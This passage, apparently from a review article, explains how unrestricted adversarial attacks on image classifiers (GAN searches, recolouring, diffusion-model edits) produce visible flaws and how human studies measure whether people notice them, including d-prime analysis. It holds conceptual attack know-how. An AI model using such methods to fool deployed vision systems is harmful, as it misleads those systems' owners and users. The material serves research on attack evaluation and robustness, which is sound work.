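After a fixed number of steps (100 to 500, depending on the attack), the program checks whether the victim gives the wrong label. If so, it accepts the picture regardless of how it looks. Otherwise, it starts again from a new random list. One variant also adjusts a layer of noise on top of the generated picture. Song and colleagues reason that small noise leaves the quality and label intact, but they allowed up to 0.3 for digits. That is nearly a third of the brightness range and could show as speckle. They allowed a tenth as much for house numbers and faces.

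They didn't catalogue the flaws in their pictures. The method suggests malformed or ambiguous shapes, along with speckle in the noisy variant.

### Recolouring a photograph

An attacker who edits a photograph starts with its shapes and textures. Fazlija and colleagues ran six editing attacks on the same 2,966 ImageNet photographs and described the visible artefacts each tended to leave.

| Attack | What it changes | Flaws |
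|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Hue and saturation | Greyish colouring |
| cAdv | Colours of selected regions | Distinct patches of colour |
| Natural Color Fool | Colours of different regions, based on typical colours | Strong, sometimes unrealistic colour across the whole picture |
| DiffAttack | A diffusion model's internal code for the picture | Altered background edges, overly smooth textures, damaged lettering |
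| AdvPP | The steps by which a diffusion model redraws the picture | Slightly sharpened edges, deformed backgrounds |
| ACA | A diffusion model's internal code for the picture | A nearly new picture, with an abstract main object and little background detail |

These descriptions of artefacts are the researchers' general impressions, not counts. Participants rated the pictures from all six attacks as clearly more modified than the originals, but their ratings don't show which flaws they noticed. The explanations below of what causes each method's flaws are therefore mostly inferences from how the attacks work.

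Hosseini and Poovendran's SemanticAdv, from 2018, is the simplest attack. It describes each pixel by hue (the kind of colour), saturation (how vivid it is) and value (the largest of its red, green and blue levels), then shifts the hue and saturation but not the value. In the tests by Fazlija and colleagues, it made up to 1,000 attempts. An orange pixel with red, green and blue levels of 200, 100 and 50 has a saturation of 0.75. Lowering the saturation to 0.25 gives roughly 200, 167 and 150, a dull beige. The same reduction across a photograph produces a grey cast but leaves shapes intact. A mild cast could pass for poor lighting or an old camera.

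The cAdv attack, by Bhattad and colleagues, recolours only parts of a picture. It divides the picture into groups of pixels and gives colour hints to a colourisation network, which predicts plausible colours for a picture. The attacker adjusts the hints until the recoloured picture fools the victim. Fazlija and colleagues used 50 hints and eight groups, of which the attack could change four. They got patches of colour, as one might expect when only half the groups change. If a boundary between groups crosses a dog's back, one side may turn purple while the other stays brown.

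Natural Color Fool, by Yuan and colleagues, tries to avoid implausible colours by recolouring each region of a picture with colours found in the same kind of region in ADE20K, a large collection of labelled scenes. However, a colour can be common for one kind of region without suiting the rest of the picture. A red wall and a green floor are both ordinary, but the photograph looks wrong if they seem to be lit by different lamps. In one example, the attack covered a photograph of a green lizard in prominent, unrealistic red.

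### Redrawing a photograph with a diffusion model

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), defines a diffusion model as one that learns to reverse a process that gradually corrupts data with noise. To make a picture, the model starts with noise and removes some of it at each step.

Many attacks edit an existing photograph using DDIM inversion, which finds a noisy code, called a latent, from which the model can rebuild the photograph. The attacker alters the latent and runs the noise removal again. This regenerates the whole image, so even parts the attacker had no reason to change may come out slightly different. Small errors in grass or gravel are hard to see, but people know exactly what letters look like, which may be why damaged text stands out.

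*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a newer diffusion attack, explains that the early steps of noise removal set the overall content of the picture and the later steps restore fine detail. Earlier attacks often go back only about a tenth of the way into the noise, partly to keep the search stable. Going further back gives an attack more freedom to change what the picture shows.

DiffAttack is designed to adjust the latent while preserving the picture's layout. A diffusion model computes attention maps, which record how strongly parts of the picture relate to each other and to the words of a text prompt. DiffAttack keeps the first kind of map close to the original's and disrupts the second. In the tests by Fazlija and colleagues, it ran only the last quarter of a 20-step process and made 30 rounds of adjustments. These constraints protect the arrangement of objects better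 than their surface detail, which is consistent with the flaws in edges, textures and lettering.

AdvPP treats the attack as drawing a picture at random from a distribution that favours two properties at once:

p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x | y_target) × p_dis(x | x_original)

The first factor is larger when the victim gives the target label, and the second when the picture keeps the content of the original. Suppose a faithful copy scores 0.01 on the first and 0.9 on the second, for a product of 0.009. A slightly deformed version that scores 0.5 and 0.1 has a product of 0.05, so the attack is more likely to produce it. A picture that fools the victim but bears no resemblance to the original might score 0.95 and 0.001, for a product of less than 0.001. The method therefore favours pictures that partly meet both aims. A diffusion model fine-tuned on the original supplies the second factor, and the attack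 adjusts each denoising step slightly in the direction that most increases the victim's confidence in the target label. Many such adjustments could leave flaws like subtly sharpened edges and bent backgrounds.

ACA searches among latents that correspond to plausible pictures. It limits how far the latent can move, but even a small move can change an animal's pose or replace the scenery. That would explain why Fazlija and colleagues got pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals. Viewers can notice the abstract main object and sparse background even without seeing the original.

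### Why searching for errors damages pictures

A generator that usually makes good pictures can still give an attacker mostly poor ones, because the attacker keeps only the pictures that the victim classifier mislabels. Suppose 2 percent of the generator's pictures are poor, and the classifier mislabels 60 percent of the poor ones but only 1 percent of the good ones. Out of 10,000 pictures, it mislabels 120 poor ones and 98 good ones, so more than half of the pictures the attacker keeps are poor.

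Now suppose a more robust victim model mislabels only 0.2 percent of the good pictures but still mislabels 60 percent of the poor ones. The attacker would keep 120 poor pictures and about 20 good ones, so the share of poor pictures among those kept rises to 86 percent. The numbers are invented, but the effect occurs whenever a victim model errs more often on poor pictures and a defence mainly reduces its errors on good ones.

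Real attacks change the latent or the generation steps in whatever direction most increases the victim model's error, rather than sampling at random. This can lead to latents unlike any the generator was trained on, from which it may produce smeared or malformed pictures. Nothing steers the search away from such pictures unless another term in the loss penalises them.

Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, measured how much a stronger attack changes the subject of a picture. They took pictures of 20 subjects, including dogs, toys and a teapot, and tried to make a classifier give each of 30 wrong labels. They then used features from a neural network to score how similar the subject was before and after the attack, where 1 means identical. A standard diffusion attack at ordinary strength produced the chosen wrong label 93.3 percent of the time, with a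 similarity of 0.953. When they raised the strength until every attempt succeeded, the similarity fell to 0.793. The overlap between the subject's outlines before and after fell much less, from 0.994 to 0.969, so most of the damage was probably to the subject's appearance within the outline.

They saw a similar trade-off when they adapted NatADiff, an attack that steers the picture towards features shared by the true and target classes. Stronger guidance raised its success rate from 31.8 to 98.8 percent, while the similarity fell from 0.941 to 0.746. The share of pairs in which software could find the subject both before and after the attack also fell, from 68 to 51 percent. The similarity scores exclude pairs where it couldn't, so they probably understate the damage. This is good evidence that stronger guidance harms the subject, but it doesn't establish that the harm comes from latents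 the generator models badly, since strong guidance can also distort a picture the generator would otherwise render well.

A more robust classifier should take larger image changes to fool. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a version of ResNet-50, a common classifier, that had been trained on adversarial examples to resist changes of up to 4/255 in each pixel. They chose it so that a successful attack would have to go beyond small pixel changes. The colour flaws they saw also appear, less strongly, in the sample pictures published with cAdv and Natural Color Fool. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the creators of those attacks may have picked flattering samples, or that the more robust classifier required more obvious changes. The published samples aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. A direct test would run the same attack against an ordinary classifier and a robust one, and show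 people a random selection of images from each.

### When the generator and the classifier disagree

Suppose an attacker asks a generator for a 1 and gets a slanted stroke with a short bar at the top, which the victim classifier labels 7. The classifier is wrong if people see a 1, but if they see a 7, it is right and the generator has drawn the wrong digit. If people can't tell, the picture has no correct label. The attacker's program records a requested 1 and a predicted label of 7 in all three cases.

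Editing attacks can also change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. This can happen when ACA turns the main object into something abstract. Recolouring a photograph usually preserves the label because the shapes don't change.

In an appendix, Song and colleagues argue that the victim is the more likely one to be wrong. They consider a linear function with m inputs and n outputs, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights are independent random numbers, none larger than K in size. If each input changes by at most ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average change per output is no more than:

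4εK√(m(m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n) + εKm

This limit is lower for a function with few inputs and many outputs, such as a generator, than for one with many inputs and few outputs, such as a classifier. Suppose a generator turns 128 numbers into the 784 pixels of a digit, and a classifier turns those pixels into ten scores. With δ at 0.01, the limit is about 144εK for the generator and 1,613εK for the classifier, roughly 11 times as high. By this reasoning, a small change in z should change the picture only slightly, while a small change in the picture can greatly change the victim's answer.

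Song and colleagues rightly call their assumptions strong. They assume that near any given input, a network behaves like a linear function with independent random weights, and they didn't prove that the result carries over to real networks, which aren't linear. Training also gives the weights structure, so when a generator thickens a pen stroke, neighbouring pixels darken together. The calculation gives only upper limits, and a function with a higher limit doesn't necessarily change more. Even a correct estimate of the average change per pixel would be a poor guide to the label, since altering a few pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. And the argument helps only if the starting picture already showed the right digit.

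The paper's own results vary by digit. In the attack on one defended classifier, workers gave the intended label to at least 80.8 percent of the pictures for every digit except 1, for which they did so only 48.3 percent of the time. So when the classifier's label for a supposed 1 differed from the intended one, the error was in the generated picture about half the time. The limits in the appendix can't explain this difference between digits, because they depend on the numbers of inputs and outputs, which are the same for every digit.

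Song and colleagues also took the pictures that had fooled one victim classifier, removed those that workers had rejected, and gave the rest to other classifiers. A normally trained network with a different design labelled 92.7 percent of them correctly, so the errors on pictures that people accepted were due mainly to the particular victim.

### How newer attacks protect the subject

Attack papers differ widely in how they assess whether their images look natural. According to Fazlija and colleagues, the SemanticAdv paper didn't assess image quality, the DiffAttack and ACA papers relied on automatic measures, and the cAdv and AdvPP papers relied on human judgements. The 2025 paper on AdvDiff also used human judgements. AdvDiff steers a diffusion model towards the victim model's errors while it generates an image. DiffAttack, whose journal version also appeared in 2025, uses attention maps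 to try to preserve the layout of a photograph. Attacks from 2026 add other safeguards.

Jiang and colleagues add a second, less prominent object to the background, which they call a carrier, to take some of the attack's changes. Their method rescales the total push at each step to a fixed size, so a push on the carrier leaves less for the subject. For example, if the push on the subject has size 3 and the push on the rest of the picture has size 4, the total is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the subject receives 3/5 of the fixed amount. If a carrier adds a push of size 12, the total becomes √(3² + 4² + 12²) = 13, and the subject receives 3/13. Jiang and colleagues proved that a carrier reduces the subject's share whenever the other pushes stay the same. They note that this doesn't guarantee a better finished picture, but their measurements support using a carrier. In the strong attacks where similarity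 fell to 0.793 without a carrier, it was 0.935 and 0.981 with two methods of adding one.

Those two results used carriers from the target class. If the attacker wants a picture of a teapot to get the label "hummingbird", the carrier is a hummingbird, so the label "hummingbird" correctly names something in the picture. The definition by Fazlija and colleagues rules out such cases. Jiang and colleagues checked that the carrier alone usually wasn't enough. When the target label wasn't in the victim's top five answers before the attack, it was there afterwards in 82.5 to 99.7 percent of cases, depending on the method. The attack was therefore mostly responsible for the change, but this doesn't make "hummingbird" a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues also blanked out the carrier in 1,130 successful pictures made by one method, with carriers of various kinds, and the victim stopped giving the target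 label in 597 of them.

Carriers that resemble the target but belong to another class avoid much of this problem. They worked nearly as well against the original victim classifier with two of the three methods, but the resulting images fooled other classifiers much less often.

Jiang and colleagues showed each of 5,400 pictures to three people, who chose its main subject from four labels. The majority chose the intended subject for all but two pictures. This is strong evidence that the pictures kept their main content, but not that they looked real.

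*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different source of visible artefacts. Many attackers can't inspect the victim model, so they design pictures to fool a substitute network and hope the pictures fool the victim too. Making pictures fool many networks can add visible features of the wrong class. Chen and colleagues instead use the victim's output probabilities to adjust the latent at each step, which tailors the changes to that victim.

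One version of their attack also steers the diffusion model towards the class that the victim classifier ranks second. This makes the attack stronger, but strong steering can add features of that class to the image. If a fox begins to look like a coyote, the answer "coyote" becomes less clearly wrong, and it is again unclear whether the generator or the classifier made the mistake. An alternative version searches close to the text prompt's original internal code for one that lowers the classifier's confidence. As evidence of image quality, Chen and colleagues report FID, an automatic measure of the distance between the features of two image sets, where lower values mean closer. Their basic attack scored 59.6, compared with 72.0 for the strongest attack that relied on a substitute network, and the search around the prompt raised FID by at most 0.7. FID gives one number for a whole set, so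 it can't show whether a particular image of a fox has gained coyote features.

Pan and colleagues attribute visible artefacts in earlier diffusion attacks to changes spread over the entire latent, including the high frequencies that carry fine detail. Their attack splits the latent into high and low frequencies and changes only the low ones, which hold the overall structure and shapes. This should reduce grain and stray texture, but it gives less protection against a bent outline or a shifted shape, because those belong to the low frequencies. Pan and colleagues illustrate the artefacts with sample pictures and report LPIPS, an automatic measure that uses a neural network's features to estimate how different two pictures look. LPIPS compares each result with its original, so it would give a worse score to a flawless new background and might miss a small but obvious flaw.

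In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) edit pictures with ordinary written instructions instead of changing a latent directly. A language model that can read images proposes a new background, different weather, or a change of material or colour, and an image editor makes the change. The attack keeps and combines the instructions that most reduce the victim model's confidence in the correct label, using at most 100 queries to the victim per picture. The instructions must not name another class, replace the object or obviously corrupt the picture. Because the editor follows written instructions and gets no signal from inside the victim, the attack is less likely to produce strange textures, though selecting for errors can still favour pictures that the editor drew badly.

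When an edited picture fools the victim, the language model compares it with the original. It checks whether the main subject is the same, whether the edit stayed within the instruction, and whether the result plausibly follows from it. If the picture fails this check, the model writes a short explanation and the search continues. The check can catch a ruined subject before the attack is counted as successful, which the GAN search could not do. But the same model proposes the edits and approves the results, so it may miss flaws that a person would see. It also judges plausibility relative to the instruction. A convincing picture of a bicycle with a fur-covered frame could perfectly satisfy an instruction to change the material, but a viewer would still assume that someone had edited it.

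## Choosing what to ask people and reading their answers

A visible flaw reveals an attack only if somebody notices it, and how often people seem to notice depends partly on what they are asked. A researcher can ask people to name what a picture shows, check it against the label a machine gave it, judge whether it is real, pick the fake out of a pair, or rate how altered it looks. These questions measure different things, so pictures that do well on one may do badly on another.

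### What does the picture show?

Asking people what a picture shows tests whether it has kept its label. Song and colleagues showed each worker ten pictures at a time, with a button for every digit and one for "N/A". They took a majority vote of five workers on each generated digit.

The attack targeted two classifiers with certified defences, which come with a proof that small pixel changes can alter only a limited share of the model's answers. Workers confirmed the intended digit in 86.6 percent of the pictures that fooled a classifier by Raghunathan and colleagues, but in only 48.3 percent of the 1s. For a second classifier, by Kolter and Wong, the figures were 88.8 and 57.3 percent. The 1s made up a tenth of the pictures but nearly two fifths of those in which workers did not confirm the intended digit. An overall figure can hide poor results for one class, so researchers should report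 the results for each class.

Workers who click carelessly will also fail to confirm labels. Song and colleagues checked for this by giving workers genuine digits from the standard dataset, and the majority answer matched the recorded label for 99.6 percent of them. The failures therefore came from the pictures. The study doesn't show whether the generator's 1s were poor from the start or the search for errors degraded them, because workers didn't label any of the generator's ordinary digits.

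A majority vote makes pictures look clearer than they are to any one person. Suppose each viewer independently has a 20 percent chance of misreading a picture. At least three out of five viewers will read it correctly 94 percent of the time, so it will usually pass. All five will read it correctly only 33 percent of the time, so it would usually fail under the unanimous rule that Brown and colleagues wrote for their bird-or-bicycle contest. If an attack has to get past a single guard, one viewer's 20 percent chance of misreading the picture matters more than either group result.

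Workers could also press "N/A" either because a picture didn't look legitimate or because it matched no digit, so we can't tell from the number of "N/A" answers how many pictures looked unrealistic and how many no longer showed a recognizable digit.

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, got much higher agreement with a better generator, StyleGAN, which builds a picture from two sets of numbers called style and noise variables. In a picture of a bedroom, the style variables control features such as the viewpoint, furniture and colours, while the noise variables control fine detail. The attack adjusts one set or the other in small steps until the classifier gives a wrong answer.

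Three workers labelled each of 4,800 adversarial pictures of cars, cats and ten kinds of scene. The majority chose the intended label for 99.2 percent of the pictures. The figure was 99.7 percent when the attack changed the noise variables and 98.7 percent when it changed the style variables, which left a few pictures unrecognisable. This is strong evidence that the pictures kept their labels, but not that they looked realistic, because workers can correctly label a bedroom even if its lamp merges with the wall.

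### Which label did the machine give?

The answer choices people are given can change a result as much as the image does. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers showed this in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, which studied whether people choose the same labels as machines. They mostly used Nguyen and colleagues' evolved fooling images, which consist of static and patterns.

Zhou and Firestone reported in 2019 that people can decipher such images. In two of their experiments, participants chose one of 48 labels for each of 48 images. The share of participants who picked the machine's label more often than the one time in 48 expected from guessing was 88 percent in one experiment and 90 percent in the other.

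Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that the average participant matched the machine on about 10 percent of the images. None of the 335 participants matched it on even half of them. Two matches out of 48 were enough to count as agreement, and half of the participants with exactly one match counted too. By that rule, 45 percent of people choosing at random would have counted as agreeing with the machine. A study of realism can mislead in the same way if it reports how many participants did better than guessing, but not how much better they did.

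They then tested how much the alternatives matter. One of their images contains a bright orange curve, which a network labels "volcano" with more than 99 percent confidence. One group of participants saw the machine's label beside three others drawn at random. Across ten such images, they chose the machine's label 49.8 percent of the time. Another group saw alternatives that also suited the image, which for the orange curve were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement fell to 28.5 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. People in the random group had apparently ruled out labels that didn't suit an orange curve, rather than seen a volcano.

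The same thing could happen in a test of label preservation. If an attack has mangled a picture of a fox, people will still choose "fox" from a list whose other options are "teapot", "church" and "bicycle", but they may not if the list contains "coyote" and "wolf". The list should include the classes that people might confuse with the intended one, and the victim model's wrong label. An "N/A" button also helps because it lets people reject every label.

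How often people agreed with the network also depended heavily on the image. Dujmović and colleagues took several fooling images that a network had put in the same class and asked people which looked most and least like a member of it. New participants who labelled these images agreed with the network well above chance on the most typical ones and below chance on the least typical, although the network was equally confident about both. For images resembling television static, agreement was at chance overall and not significantly higher for any single image. Even for images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks, a randomly chosen person and network agreed only about 10 percent of the time when the alternative labels were plausible.

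For an attack that is supposed to preserve the label, a match between people's choices and the model's wrong answer would be a warning sign. If a model labels a picture of a cat "dog", and people who have to pick a wrong label also pick "dog" over equally plausible alternatives, the picture probably contains visible dog-like features. But those people may still clearly see a cat, so the question doesn't establish whether the label has changed. It also doesn't measure whether the picture looks real.

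Viewing time can affect such answers. Dujmović and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues showed people photographs for about 70 milliseconds. Participants were slightly more likely to call a cat a dog if an attack had altered the photograph to make models classify it as a dog, and their accuracy fell by less than 10 percent.

### Is it real or fake?

Poursaeed and colleagues also asked workers to judge each picture as real or fake. The workers called 74.3 percent of the noise-based adversarial pictures real, and 70.8 percent of the style-based ones. These figures are hard to interpret alone, because the workers may have called the other pictures fake for several reasons: flaws that the attack added, flaws that StyleGAN leaves in all its pictures, or a general suspicion that would also have led them to call some genuine photographs fake.

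Poursaeed and colleagues also tested 2,400 unattacked StyleGAN pictures, and workers called 74.7 percent of them real. The attacked pictures came from the same generator and went through the same test, so StyleGAN's usual flaws and the workers' general suspicion should affect both groups about equally. The difference between the groups is therefore a fair estimate of the attack's effect. It was 0.4 percentage points for the noise-based attack, which could easily be chance with 2,400 pictures in each group, and 3.9 points for the style-based attack, which is probably a real but small effect.

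This result applies to an attack that stopped as soon as it succeeded. Against an ordinary classifier of scenes, cars and cats, the attack needed an average of 3.7 steps with the noise variables and 6.8 with the style variables. It would need more steps against a classifier that was harder to fool, and the extra changes might be easier to see.

The comparison doesn't establish that the pictures look like photographs, though Poursaeed and colleagues claim that people's judgements verified that their pictures "look indistinguishable from natural images". Supporting that claim requires a control group of genuine photographs. Workers judged 2,400 genuine photographs, but Poursaeed and colleagues give no rate for these in their description of the results.

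The missing figure could change the conclusion. If workers had called 75 percent of the photographs real, they could hardly have distinguished the style-based pictures from photographs. At 95 percent, they would have wrongly suspected 5 percent of the photographs while correctly suspecting 29 percent of the style-based pictures. In both cases the attack would have added little to the generator's flaws. But in the second case, an attacker who needed to pass the pictures off as photographs would have a problem, because viewers could often spot StyleGAN's pictures with or without the attack.

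An attack that edits photographs needs a similar intermediate control, because the editing process can leave flaws even without an attack. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a photograph into a short code and rebuilds the photograph from it. The attack alters the code before the photograph is rebuilt. Compressing and rebuilding the photographs without an attack gave an average LPIPS distance of 0.118 from the originals, compared with 0.235 for the full attack. People could judge the originals, the rebuilt versions and the attacked versions separately. Any difference in their judgments between the originals and the rebuilt versions would come from the autoencoder, and any further difference would come from the attack.

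The wording of the question should also suit the pictures. "Real or fake" makes sense for a bedroom that StyleGAN generated from scratch, but "original or modified" doesn't, since no original exists. "Original or modified" works better for a photograph whose colours someone has changed, because a viewer might reasonably call a picture of a real dog in a real garden real, even after noticing the change. Two studies that ask different questions could get very different percentages for the same picture.

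### Which of the two is fake?

People differ in how readily they call a picture fake, and a pair test largely removes this problem. The viewer sees a genuine picture and an adversarial one and has to say which is which, so suspecting every picture doesn't help. Someone who can't tell them apart will be right half the time.

Song and colleagues paired each adversarial digit with a randomly chosen genuine one and asked workers which was synthetic. For comparison, they made a second set of adversarial digits with a standard norm-bounded attack, raising its limit until it fooled the classifiers about as often as their own attack did. The limit was 0.31 of the brightness range against the classifier by Raghunathan and colleagues, and 0.2 against the one by Kolter and Wong.

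| Classifier under attack | Generated pictures identified | Norm-bounded pictures identified |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 76.8% | 92.9% |
| Kolter and Wong | 78.2% | 87.6% |

The generated pictures were harder to spot in both cases. The comparison with the Kolter and Wong classifier probably understates the difference, because the norm-bounded attack succeeded only 83.5 percent of the time, compared with 88.8 percent for the generated pictures. To match that rate, the norm-bounded attack would have needed larger changes, which people would presumably have noticed more often.

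People still picked out more than three quarters of the generated pictures. The study had no pairs containing ordinary pictures from the same generator, so it's unclear how much of this was due to the attack.

The result of a pair test also depends on which image is used for comparison. A recoloured photograph, such as one made with the cAdv attack by Bhattad and colleagues, can be paired with its own original or with an unrelated photograph. The original makes any visible recolouring obvious, whereas with an unrelated photograph the viewer has to judge whether the colours look natural. Pairing with the original is right only if real viewers will have it for comparison. Otherwise, random unrelated photographs are closer to what they will face.

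Pairing adversarial pictures with random genuine ones carries a different risk. If the adversarial pictures are all square and the genuine ones are not, or if only one set is heavily compressed, people can learn to tell them apart by that difference. Both sets need the same size, file format and mix of subjects, or a high score may have nothing to do with the attack.

Very different sets of pictures can also produce the same average accuracy. Suppose that 54 percent of an attack's pictures have a glaring flaw that everyone spots, and the other 46 percent are perfect, so that people can only guess. Accuracy will be about 77 percent, almost exactly what Song and colleagues found for one classifier. It could also be 77 percent if every picture had the same slight oddity. In the first case, an attacker could use only the perfect pictures, so researchers should publish the accuracy for each picture.

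### Measuring sensitivity

Percentages from pair tests and real-or-fake questions are not directly comparable. Researchers who study perception convert both to sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime".

The definition of sensitivity (d′) assumes that a number can represent how fake each picture looks to a viewer. For genuine pictures, these numbers follow a bell-shaped normal curve. For adversarial pictures, they follow another with the same width but perhaps a higher average. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of a curve's width. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and people can't tell the two kinds of picture apart. The curves overlap a good deal if d′ is 1 and hardly at all if it is 3.

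A viewer who sees one picture at a time must choose a threshold and call anything above it fake. The hit rate, H, is the share of adversarial pictures that the viewer calls fake. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of genuine pictures that the viewer calls fake. Sensitivity is then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z is the normal quantile, which converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 because half the curve lies below its average, and z(0.84) is about 1 because 84 percent of it lies below a point one standard deviation higher.

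The false-alarm rate matters because the threshold alone can greatly change the hit rate. Suppose two viewers are equally good at telling the pictures apart, each with a d′ of 1. A trusting viewer who calls only 5 percent of genuine pictures fake will catch 26 percent of the adversarial ones, while a suspicious viewer who calls half of the genuine pictures fake will catch 84 percent. If a study reported only hits, the attack would look excellent with the first viewer and poor with the second.

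In a pair test, the viewer compares two impressions and picks the picture that seems more fake. On average the impressions differ by d′. Both of them vary, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 rather than 1. The viewer is right whenever the adversarial picture has the higher number, which happens with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the share of the standard normal curve below a given point. Turning this around gives

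d′ = √2 × z(accuracy)

People identified the generated digits 76.8 percent of the time, which gives a z of 0.73 and a d′ of about 1.0. They identified the norm-bounded digits 92.9 percent of the time, which gives a z of 1.47 and a d′ of about 2.1. Against the other classifier, d′ is about 1.1 for the generated digits and 1.6 for the norm-bounded ones. People's sensitivity was therefore lower for the generated digits than for the norm-bounded ones, by about half in the first comparison and a third in the second, but it stayed well above zero.

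The calculation assumes that the two curves have the same width and that viewers don't favour the picture on the left, and either assumption may be wrong. Pooling everyone's answers before calculating d′ usually gives a lower value than calculating d′ for each person and averaging, because a few very perceptive viewers raise the average d′ more than the average percentage. If a study publishes only pooled percentages, the d′ calculated from them is therefore rough, but good enough to compare results from different kinds of question.

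### When 57 percent is not close to guessing

Shaar and colleagues showed eight participants one picture at a time and asked, "Is this image original or modified?" They used 50 clean photographs and 50 pictures from each of four attacks: their own latent transfer attack, DiffAttack, P2FA and GI-FGSM. The last two alter pixels directly.

Participants called 57.0 percent of the DiffAttack pictures original, compared with 91.5 percent of the clean photographs. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, the two rates would have been about the same. Shaar and colleagues give 50 percent as the chance level, but comparing the 57.0 percent with that figure makes it look as though participants were doing little better than guessing.

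The hit rate is 100 − 57.0 = 43.0 percent, and the false-alarm rate is 100 − 91.5 = 8.5 percent. Sensitivity is therefore

d′ = z(0.430) − z(0.085) = −0.18 + 1.37 ≈ 1.2

In a pair test, a d′ of 1.2 corresponds to an accuracy of about 80 percent. By this measure, people distinguished DiffAttack pictures from photographs slightly better than Song and colleagues' workers distinguished generated digits from genuine ones. The same calculation gives much higher values for the other attacks.

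| Attack | Pictures called original | d′ | Equivalent accuracy in a pair test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 1.20 | 80% |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 2.24 | 94% |
| Latent transfer attack | 19.0% | 2.25 | 94% |
| P2FA | 11.5% | 2.57 | 97% |

After the conversion, DiffAttack is still clearly the hardest of the four to notice, as Shaar and colleagues concluded, but it no longer appears nearly undetectable. This agrees with the result of Fazlija and colleagues, whose participants rated DiffAttack pictures as clearly more modified than the originals.

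The percentage of correct answers would have given a third impression, because it depends on people's threshold and the type of test as well as their sensitivity. Participants correctly judged 43.0 percent of the DiffAttack pictures and 91.5 percent of the clean ones, an average of 67 percent. People with the same sensitivity but a more neutral threshold would average about 73 percent, and they would reach 80 percent in a pair test. Anyone who compares 67 percent accuracy in one study with 77 percent in another could therefore rank the attacks in the wrong order.

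With only eight participants, these figures are uncertain, and Shaar and colleagues call their study a "directional signal". The estimate depends heavily on the small number of clean photographs that people called modified. If the false-alarm rate had been 5 percent instead of 8.5, d′ would have been about 1.5, and at 12 percent it would have been about 1.0, which is still well above zero.

Mixing the pictures may also have helped DiffAttack, since the random order may have placed the subtler changes among pictures with obvious noise. Someone who has just seen several noisy pictures may take "modified" to mean noisy and not count a slightly smeared background. A session with only clean photographs and DiffAttack pictures would avoid this.

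False alarms matter just as much when a study compares two strengths of the same attack. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* tests a norm-bounded attack at limits of 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps and checks its visibility with a small human study. If viewers in such a study called 40 percent of the attacked pictures perturbed at a limit of 16 and 30 percent at a limit of 8, those figures alone would not determine how well they could see the changes. At the limit of 16, their sensitivity would be zero if they also called 40 percent of the clean pictures perturbed, but about 1.0, equivalent to 77 percent correct in a pair test, if they called only 10 percent of the clean pictures perturbed.

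The fall in hits from 40 to 30 percent doesn't establish that the smaller changes are harder to see either. If viewers wrongly call 20 percent of clean pictures perturbed when tested at the higher limit and 13 percent at the lower one, d′ is about 0.6 at both limits, and viewers are just less willing to call any picture perturbed at the lower limit.

### How altered does it look?

A yes-or-no question doesn't record how sure people are. Someone who is almost sure that a picture is genuine and someone who is barely willing to accept it will both answer "original". Fazlija and colleagues instead asked people to rate how modified each picture seemed, which can pick up suspicions too slight to make someone answer "modified".

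Ratings need the same controls as other judgements, which is why Fazlija and colleagues compare the averages for altered and untouched pictures. A small difference between these averages could mean that everyone was slightly more doubtful about every altered picture, or that a few altered pictures were obvious fakes while the rest aroused no suspicion. The obvious fakes would matter far more to an attacker who has only one chance.

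Researchers can recover some of this detail by treating each point on the scale as a possible threshold. On a five-point scale, they might first count only ratings of 5 as "fake", then ratings of 4 or 5, and so on, calculating hits and false alarms each time. This shows how many altered pictures a viewer would catch at each threshold and how many genuine ones they would wrongly reject. Fazlija and colleagues define imperceptibility by the difference between the average ratings, so a claim of imperceptibility still needs an equivalence test to show that this difference is small enough.

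## Running a study that can support a claim of imperceptibility

To show that people can't see an attack's changes, researchers need raters who would notice a visible edit and a statistical test that can show two averages are close. Fazlija and colleagues designed the SCOOTER protocol to provide both. None of the seven attacks they tested with it passed.

### Finding people who can see edits

Fazlija and colleagues recruit through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They admit only people whose Prolific profiles report fluent English and normal colour vision. Filtering on existing profiles should stop people from tailoring their answers to the study, although SCOOTER's template advertisement states both requirements. Participants must use a laptop or desktop computer.

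Someone who completes the study receives £2.70 for an expected 18 minutes, or £9 an hour. People receive 10p if they fail the colour-vision test, 90p if they fail the comprehension check and £1.73 if they fail the attention checks in the main task. Paying 50 people who finish costs £135, and Fazlija and colleagues estimate the total cost at about £215 per attack, including pay for those they exclude. In *How Real Is Real?*, which describes the prototype, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) originally proposed recruiting 690 people per attack so that every picture would get at least ten ratings.

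The colour-vision test consists of five patterns of coloured dots, four of which hide a digit. A single mistake ends the session. Most of the attacks alter colours, so a rater who can't see those changes would make the attacks seem harder to detect than they are. Although everyone had already reported normal colour vision, between 10 and 21 people failed the test in each of the first six studies. Many of them never chose the option "I don't see a digit", so the test probably screens out careless people as well as colour-blind ones.

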